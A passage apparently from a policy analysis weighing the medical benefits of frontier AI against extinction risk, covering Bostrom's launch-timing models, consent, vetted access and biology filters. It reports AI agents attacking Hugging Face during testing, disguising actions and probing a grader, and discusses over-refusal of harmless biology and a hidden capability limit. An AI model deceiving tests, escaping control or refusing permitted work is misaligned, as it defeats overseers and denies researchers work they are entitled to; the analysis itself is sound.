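| GPT-6.2's binders for five targets | Public model with specialised tools | Small, as long as GPT-6.2 remains available |
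| The top score on MotifBench | Unreleased model | Better designs, if the score holds up in the laboratory |
| Hundreds of mathematical proofs | Unreleased model | Further proofs that outsiders would have found with it |

None of the evidence from patients depends on an unreleased frontier model. This is a serious weakness for Premise 3. The scientific benefits that do depend on one are nearly all in mathematics, apart from an unconfirmed gain in protein design.

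Critics fairly reply that the clinical record is years behind the technology. Work on a drug now in Phase III began when AI was far weaker, so the record would look much the same even if the models of 2026 were about to transform medicine. The absence of cures so far is therefore weak evidence against cures later, but it does mean that the case for a large medical loss from withholding advanced AI rests on a forecast.

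Withholding a model sets a drug project back by no more than the length of the delay or the time the model would have saved, whichever is shorter. Suppose a new model would shorten a 12-year project by one year. If its developer withholds it for six months, scientists can wait for it, and the drug arrives six months late. If the developer withholds it for three years, scientists can start with older tools and lose one year. A permanent restriction is much worse if only the model could find a cure, because patients would never get it.

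Restrictions on particular questions raise a different problem. Fable was public when it refused to help Patro with the genomics program, so he lost only the difference between Fable and the older model it offered instead. That difference may be small for routine programming, but the loss could be large for a biologist whose research depends on a topic that every strong model refuses to discuss. GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model that OpenAI offers only to approved customers, is one attempt to avoid that loss.

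Small laboratories would probably also lose more than large drug companies. A large company already has protein designers who know how to use RFdiffusion, while a small laboratory may not. A general model that explains the tools and runs them could let the laboratory take on a project it would never otherwise have attempted.

### Whether better models could remove the bottlenecks

Optimists have a stronger argument than anything in the current drug pipeline, which is that the obstacles Koller and Teslo describe are partly scientific problems that a sufficiently capable AI could also work on. Amodei expects AI to invent new ways of measuring disease and to build better laboratory models of human biology. It might also help governments redesign trials. On this view, it is a mistake to predict the value of powerful AI from today's bottlenecks, because powerful AI would change them.

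One possibility is a better surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts whether a patient will benefit later. A trial could measure bone density, for example, instead of waiting years for people to break bones. Teslo agrees that AI can help find such signs. But getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took a 12-year effort, held up by problems outside the science. Different companies owned the data, few had a reason to pay for something their competitors could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque.

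A 2015 study that Teslo cites estimated that bringing a new treatment to market one year sooner would increase research spending by 7–23%. If AI helped establish better surrogate endpoints, which can shorten trials, it could speed up drugs already in development and also bring money into diseases that companies now avoid.

KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes how companies are also using AI to simulate trials before they recruit anyone. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year for del-desiran, a drug for a rare form of muscular dystrophy, but it failed a late-stage trial and the company lost $30 billion in market value. A simulation that predicted this failure would have been very valuable. So far, there is little evidence that simulations raise the share of drugs that succeed in people. Simulations also need human data, which Teslo thinks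 are too scarce because early trials are slow to run.

The investors Primack and Rychlewski consulted disagree about how far this will go. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to fundamentally disrupt the industry once researchers have more data on cells and populations, and eventually quantum computers. He also wants regulatory reform. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will mostly speed up statistics and medical writing, and that companies will still enrol patients at hundreds of sites much as they do now.

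Reform would reduce some of the delay without any new AI. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. In the United States, researchers usually need to apply to the FDA first. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. A country that adopted Australia's system would get faster trials whether or not AI companies released their newest models, and it would benefit more from those models once they came out.

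The clearest test of the optimists' case will be whether drugs designed with the newest general models pass Phase II much more often than the usual one in three. Those drugs still have to get through animal tests and Phase I, so Phase II results are probably several years away.

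## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Deciding whether to delay requires comparing those deaths with a risk of extinction. The most detailed attempt at this comparison is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks when people should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well those now alive will live. Under most of the assumptions he tries, they should want it soon, even if the risk is high.

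His argument is about superintelligence, which he thinks could cure ageing. Withholding one of this year's models is a much smaller decision, and the same calculation leads to a very different conclusion.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because a person can survive roulette by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die unless medicine changes radically.

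His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if the probability *x* of universal death satisfies

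(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A general formula allows for life to get better as well as longer. Write *m*₀ for the yearly chance of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ for the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quality of life before and after. Launching beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

When the yearly chance of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so here *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Making life twice as good raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it was already close to 100%.

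The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The formula also assumes that people will live long lives whenever AI doesn't kill everyone. Suppose a superintelligence that kills nobody has only a 1 in 100 chance of conquering ageing, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Life expectancy after its launch is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the limit falls to about 25%.

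The treatment might not reach everyone, either. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, a scenario one reader of the paper raised, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

### Whether anyone should accept a 97% risk

The 97% figure drew a lot of criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One reader noticed a footnote where Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would then be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the certain deaths of 97% of people monstrous, but the reader thought a 97% chance of extinction was even worse, because the 3% who survived the first launch could rebuild and have descendants.

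Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, developing AI raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He included it because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. He added that killing randomly chosen people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance isn't, even if the numbers are identical.

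The reply is fair about the 97% figure. But the reader's objection also applies to Bostrom's more careful models, in which launching is still optimal at risks most people would find appalling. In one model that includes several of the complications below, the risk starts at 50%, and the best time to launch is when it is still 20.6%.

### Choosing a date

A government could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk and launch later. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and research shrinks *p* at a rate *k* per year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about *kp*. People also get to live that year as they would have anyway, which is worth *m*₁, since one year is 1/1,400 of the life a successful launch would give them. Against this, a share *m*₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of the long life. Waiting therefore pays as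 long as

*kp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*),

and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 (a little over 0.1 because the formula treats the fall as continuous). The launch should then come at

*p* = (0.0250 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.4 years to fall to 19%. Launching immediately would give people a life expectancy of 700 years, while waiting would give them about 910. If the risk starts at 5%, it is already below 19%, so there is no reason to wait. A one-year delay would reduce life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,305.

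These results match the formula in Bostrom's appendix and the waiting times in his main table. One entry in that table is wrong. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who reran the model found that the wait should be about 31.4 years.

The model's optimal wait is longest when safety research is moderately fast. Starting from a 50% risk, the optimal wait is zero if research removes 1% of the risk a year, 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. This is because slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a delay, while fast research soon removes most of it. So a person who thinks safety research is hopeless has a reason to launch now on this model, provided they care only about their own generation's lifespan and the risk is below the 97% limit.

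Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts each later year by 3%. Life after a successful launch may be twice as good. And people may value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth, as most do who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. This is how long people should wait if research removes 10% of the risk a year:

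| What the model counts | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| And discounts later years by 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And makes later life twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And values each added year a little less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

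The complications change the dates by a few years at most. Discounting matters far more if safety research makes no progress. If the risk stayed at 50% forever, the best choice would be to launch at once under the first row's assumptions and never to launch under the second's.

### How fast people die while they wait

One of the model's simplifications exaggerates the harm of waiting. A constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year, while the real number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are young enough to have a very small chance of dying this year and a much larger one in a few decades, so far fewer of them would die during a short wait than the model implies.

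If we use the real death rate of about 0.76% a year instead of 2.5%, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 20, and if it starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. These waits are slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a person who accepts all of Bostrom's values could reasonably want to wait a decade or more.

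### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Afterward, they can examine the real system, test it under restrictions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress for a few months, slower progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

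In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system is ready, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 30% when the system is ready and 21% at the end of those 3.6 months. The drop from 30% to 21% would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and reduces the risk to about 15%.

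He also lets decision-makers speed up development before the system exists, and in many of his scenarios it is then best to do so. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk in the same scenario starts at 20%, for example, the best plan is to build the system as early as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom's argument gives some support to keeping a finished system inside the company for a while, but much less to slowing development. Critics who cite him against all withholding misread him, as do defenders of pacing who cite only his case for a pause. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

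His model allows a catastrophe only at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while the company was still testing them. If a superintelligence could escape during the pause, rushing to build one and then stopping to study it would be much more dangerous than it is in his model. He also assumes the burst of safety progress, which depends partly on AI being good at safety research. So far, that research is one of the things models are worst at judging.

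### What safety tests add

A fixed pause is a crude policy because it ignores what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore builds another version in which the new system's risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown, and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time.

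Tests like this are good at catching very dangerous systems but bad at distinguishing between less dangerous ones. Assuming no improvement between tests, a system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row, while one with a 5% risk has an 86% chance. The chance is 73% for a system with a 10% risk and 51% for one with a 20% risk.

The best policy is to launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk, because waiting longer isn't worth the extra deaths once a system has passed enough tests.

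Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on a failure. A harder problem is that he allows for tests that give the wrong result by chance, but not for a system that cheats on them. In July, the agents disguised some of what they did and tried hard to work out how the grader worked. A dangerous system that could recognise a test might pass every time, and a long run of passes would make people more confident for no good reason.

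### A three-month hold on one model

The same method works for a much smaller decision, such as a company withholding its newest model for three months. In a hypothetical example, the model would bring forward treatments that prevent 1% of all deaths, and withholding it delays those treatments by three months. The 1% figure is a generous assumption for one model, since the treatments would save about 620,000 people a year, roughly as many as AIDS kills.

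About 15.5 million people die in three months, and 1% of that is 155,000. If every life counts equally, the hold is worth its cost if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by more than

155,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0019%,

or about 1 in 50,000. Counting years of life makes the hold easier to justify, because people who die of disease tend to be old. If each of them loses 10 years, and each victim of an extinction would lose 40, the figure is about 1 in 200,000.

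If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, as Hubinger believes, a three-month hold needs to remove only about one five-thousandth of that risk to be justified. If the chance is 0.1%, the hold needs to remove about a fiftieth of the risk, which is a lot to expect from three months.

If the hold removes no risk, as when a developer spends the three months on marketing, nothing offsets the 155,000 deaths. But the example assumes that the model would have prevented those deaths, and the medical evidence so far gives little reason to think that any single model would. If the model would have saved nobody, the hold causes no deaths, though it may still delay researchers.

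The hold does much more harm if it also delays superintelligence by three months and superintelligence would cure ageing. All 15.5 million people who die in those three months would then miss the cure.

| Decision | Who loses a longer life | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one model for three months | 155,000 people | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Delay superintelligence by three months | 15.5 million people | About 1 in 500 |
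| Never build superintelligence | Everyone | 97 in 100 |

The last two rows use Bostrom's assumptions about what success would bring, and the middle row also assumes that success is otherwise nearly certain. If it isn't, the delay causes fewer additional deaths, because some of those 15.5 million people would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

Each decision about delay needs its own calculation. Bostrom's 97% figure is an argument against giving up superintelligence forever, but it has no bearing on whether a company should test a model for another three months. Defenders of withholding likewise can't use the 1 in 50,000 figure to justify a halt of many years.

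### Other ways to save the same people

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But they think a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save.

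They think people who are dying today have better options. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from AI built for narrow tasks. Doctors could also preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They argue that a superintelligence able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain.

Their criticism applies to the simplest of Bostrom's models, which offers two choices, but not to the later ones, which compare launch dates and often favor waiting. Those models can allow for much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. If the risk starts at 99%, the best wait in Bostrom's basic timing model is 15.9 years when the risk falls by 10% a year and 35.5 years when it falls by 1% a year. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and how soon anyone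 could make it safe.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In the scenario described earlier, which starts from a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1 if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system was ready. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. One reader found this omission strange because the paper models the pace of safety research in so much detail.

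The gap matters most for young people. A 25-year-old might live to benefit from 50 more years of ordinary medical research, while an 85-year-old probably won't live another ten. Bostrom thinks current techniques for preserving brains may already work, but hardly anyone signs up. Brain preservation is therefore a weak answer to the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, particularly as nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

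### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but preventing future people from being born doesn't make it worse. The total view, its main rival here, counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live.

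The two views give very different answers. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that, on the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a one-percentage-point better chance of a billion-year future is worth 10 million years of it, so a delay of a few decades is trivial by comparison. He also wrote that people who take the person-affecting view would have to balance speed against safety, so the 2026 paper develops an old idea of his more than it reverses one.

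The total view doesn't justify waiting forever, because war, pandemics and other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared these background dangers with the risk of launching, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 22 years, until the launch risk is a little under 1%. With the same 10% risk, Bostrom's basic timing model recommends launching immediately.

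Even partial acceptance of the total view can lead to a long wait in Bostrom's model. One LessWrong reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in the main table became at least four years later.

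It is disputed whether people care that much about future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström writes that he does, and that a calculation that ignores this leaves out some of what he wants. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

People on the other side of the LessWrong debate pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which respondents asked in the plainest way did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. One of Bostrom's critics said that governments plan for the climate and nuclear waste well beyond most voters' lifetimes. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on these than on amenities for people alive now, and the critic agreed that governments don't care as much about future people as about present ones.

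This evidence suggests that people give future generations some weight, though less than they give themselves. In the reader's calculation, even a small weight extends the wait from months to more than a decade. Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends on a nearly pure person-affecting view, which few people seem to hold.

Bostrom doesn't claim to hold it either. He told his critics that he wouldn't argue that it is correct, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth studying separately. Häggström finds this infuriating. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He also worries that powerful people will use the paper to justify racing ahead. When another critic predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

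An argument isn't wrong just because people may misuse it. But Häggström has a point about emphasis, because the paper concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A botched operation kills only the patient, while an AI catastrophe could also kill the patient's grandchildren. Häggström is a little unfair when he cites the paper as recommending an immediate launch at a 95% risk, since in the main table that recommendation applies only if waiting would make AI no safer.

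People also disagree about whether and why human extinction would be bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres describes three positions: that extinction is bad only because it harms those who go through it, that it is also bad because of the future it prevents, and that it would be good for humanity to be gone. People who hold either of the first two positions have good reason to avoid a violent extinction, but they disagree about how much delay would be justified to avoid one.

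### How much extra wealth is worth

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers a technology that would make the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. How much risk people should take depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they consume more. The parameter γ (gamma) measures this. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when γ is 1, and cuts it to an eighth when γ is 3.

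In slides about the work, Jones (2025) reports that people should accept a one-time 33% risk in exchange for 10% annual growth if γ is 1, but a risk of 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3. As he puts it, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and people who already live well would prefer more years of life.

The sudden drop occurs because greater wealth can benefit a person only up to a limit when γ is above 1. At γ = 3, unlimited consumption is worth no more than a 50% rise would be if every extra dollar mattered as much as the first. Someone who values their life at many times their yearly income would accept little risk of death for that gain.

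The limit rises again if AI also saves lives. Jones finds that even with γ at 3, people should accept an existential risk of about 25% if AI would halve the death rate. Dying from AI is no different from dying of cancer for the person who dies, so only the total risk of death matters.

Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that a big fall in the death rate might justify a large gamble, but that cheaper goods and faster growth wouldn't, at least for people who are already comfortable. So the case against withholding depends heavily on the medical forecast. If AI brings mostly wealth, Jones's more cautious figures would justify giving up a lot of growth to avoid a risk of a few per cent.

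These models are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that searched for the best length of pause. With the corrected code, the best choice in some cases is to pause.

Spending money on safety may be better than either racing or waiting. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from how much Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. This implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national income annually. In most versions of the full model, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. This case for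 spending depends on the money reducing the risk.

### The old and the sick

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between people who have 60 years left and people who have five. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's timing formula a person with 60 years left would wait to launch until the risk fell to about 13%. A person with five years left would launch at about 65%, since they probably won't be alive when the risk is much lower. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from advanced AI.

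Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have little time to wait and poor people tend to die sooner. He considers the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more of it, which would favour the young and justify a longer wait. But he thinks this view wrongly assumes that old age must be as miserable as it is today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

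Many of those patients would also refuse to gamble with their grandchildren's lives. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. But the concerns seem unequal, because most families would not consider a grandmother's expected death at 85 as great a loss as a six-year-old's death from a failed launch.

The old and the sick have a stronger claim to early access when the danger is smaller. They are the people most likely to die during a three-month hold on a useful medical model. If the hold would barely reduce the risk to anyone else, there is good reason to give them priority and release the model, or at least let their doctors use it.

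### Consent

Another weakness of the surgery analogy is that surgeons get the patient's consent before operating. Häggström thinks a developer should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper, which Häggström takes as showing a "shockingly elitist mindset". Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families to run the risk.

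When someone raised a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but still needs somebody to explain the odds. His paper is meant to help with that, whoever ends up deciding. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the result without asking anyone.

A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem, because those who voted no would die along with everyone else if the launch failed. Patients could make a similar complaint, since nobody asks them before a company withholds a model that might help cure them. But a decision to withhold, unlike a failed launch, can be reversed.

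## Whether vetted access can preserve the benefits

If scientists could use models that are withheld from the public, nobody would have to choose between safety and new medicines. Several AI companies tried to arrange this kind of access in 2026. So far it has worked best for established American organisations, which usually got access first.

Vetted access can't make up for every kind of withholding. Nobody can apply to use a model that OpenAI keeps in-house, and if the whole industry slows down, approved scientists have to wait for better models along with everyone else.

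### The restricted releases of 2026

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work rather than releasing it to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, let companies that run critical infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, which it declined to name, from 15 countries and in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

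Glasswing was for security work, so it did little for biologists. On 16 April, OpenAI offered them GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. At first, only approved business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. Since 11 September, eligible organisations in any country have been able to apply.

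On 30 September, Google similarly withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic meanwhile began selling one model in two forms: Fable, for everyone, and Mythos, which has fewer filters, for approved organisations. The latest pair came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which costs the same as Fable.

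Most scientists lose very little under this arrangement. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of how well AI agents do scientific research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's filters intervened. A physicist who never asks about viruses or hacking therefore gives up almost nothing by using the public version. The arrangement is harder on biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks like the work Anthropic wants to block.

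### Identity checks

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an authorised representative of an organisation has to verify the organisation and describe the planned research. OpenAI reviews the application, and a verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms and chooses which employees can use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to the university's other laboratories.

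Approval also has two levels. The lower level, Discovery, provides an older model under stricter monitoring for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The higher level, Research, requires a further review. OpenAI offers its newest biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, only to a limited set of the organisations that have passed that review.

These checks shut out some honest people. An independent researcher has no organisation to vouch for them. OpenAI has a separate plan for academic laboratories without a business agreement, but only at American universities. A small laboratory elsewhere has to apply as a business customer would.

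The checks can also admit the wrong people. They should work fairly well against a lone extremist with no scientific background, but a government weapons programme can employ real biologists at a real institute with many publications. The users who worried Anthropic in September already had laboratories and trained staff, so some of them might look well qualified on an application. An honest organisation can have a dishonest employee or lose a password.

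### Topic filters

A filter screens requests regardless of who makes them. Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI models that scan Fable's work for signs of a dangerous task. When a classifier flags a biology request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 5, usually answers it instead.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company decided which biology questions to block. It launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which produced the 85% cut in August. As a safety margin, it still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

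No classifier could correctly sort every biology question as safe or dangerous from its wording alone. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. An attacker can describe dangerous work in the same terms as a vaccine researcher, and Anthropic thinks sophisticated attackers know how to do this.

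Filters can also fail in ways that users don't notice. Anthropic originally set Fable 5 to limit its help with building frontier AI models and not to tell the user. It estimated that this would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but after researchers objected, it made the limits visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal because researchers who don't know that an answer was weakened have no reason to switch to another model, and may abandon a good idea or publish a false result about what the model can do.

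### Why companies combine the two

A filter on its own can block far more honest questions than harmful ones, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that people ask a million biology questions and 100 of them are part of an attempt to cause harm. A strict filter catches 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It blocks 99 harmful questions and about 50,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 500 blocked questions is harmful.

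A looser filter might catch 80% of the harmful questions and wrongly flag 0.5% of the honest ones. It would block only about 5,000 honest questions but let 20 harmful ones through.

Now suppose an identity check removes 95 of the 100 harmful questions before the looser filter runs. The number of harmful questions that get through is

5 × 0.2 = 1,

the same as with the strict filter, while honest users lose a tenth as many answers. This is the best argument for vetted access. Knowing who is asking lets a company relax its filters without taking more risk.

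The example favors vetting by assuming that every honest person passes the check and that all harmful questions are equally dangerous. The five harmful questions that get past the check would probably come from the most capable attackers, because they are the ones who can obtain good credentials.

### What the filters cost honest researchers

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes programmers and accountants who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often a virologist gets blocked.

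A better measure is BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped to reanalyse the trial of novices. Experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The top tier covers the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle tier covers risky research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to do, and the bottom tier covers harmless biology, including some that is close to risky research. A model serving the general public should refuse prompts in the top two tiers and answer those in the bottom one.

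SecureBio now reruns the test regularly because developers change their filters after release. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that two models' scores have changed recently.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99% throughout | 37.3% on 29 October, 56.7% on 5 November |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% in early October, about 80% a month later | About 97–99% |

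Neither model does well on both measures. Opus 5.5 refuses almost all the hazardous prompts but also fails to answer about 43% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 answers nearly all the harmless prompts but also about a fifth of the hazardous ones.

The rise in the Opus score supports the view that safety and access can go together. In one week, the share of harmless prompts that Anthropic's model answered rose by about 19 percentage points, while the number of hazardous prompts it refused hardly changed. At least on this test, much of the earlier blocking had therefore added almost no protection.

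SecureBio deliberately included borderline prompts, so the 43% figure isn't the share of a working biologist's questions that Opus would refuse. A biologist may ask few borderline questions in an ordinary week, or a great many if the laboratory studies viruses. BioTIER also tests the responses that members of the public get. It doesn't measure how many honest scientists apply for vetted access, how long they wait or how many the companies turn away, and those numbers would matter more for judging whether vetted access can preserve the benefits.

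Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly refused a question, described on bede.im, about how saponin works in clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers. All four open-weight models that he and Bede Constantinides tried answered it, and DeepSeek's best answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

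The two open-weight models that outscored the older Opus 5 ran at the maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran at a lower one. At that lower setting, the open models scored between 60% and 75%, no better than Opus 5.

One prompt can't show how often a filter blocks useful medical research. Constantinides also describes Claude's filters as erratic. He writes that in a single week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short DNA sequence, a basic idea in genetics) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. He ran the saponin test in September, before the improvement that SecureBio measured, so Opus 5.5 might answer the same question today.

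### Who gets left out

Large drug companies have lawyers, security staff and people to handle paperwork, which most university laboratories lack. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists, the scientists most likely to develop new medicines, to its Opus models, which were not its best.

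Permission to use a model isn't always enough to benefit from it, either. When Claude designed new protein binders for Anthropic, the company let it spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the vast majority of protein designers couldn't afford this. Anthropic then had Claude speed up more than 30 of the field's specialist tools, by about fourfold on average, and published the code for anyone to use, including people who would fail an identity check.

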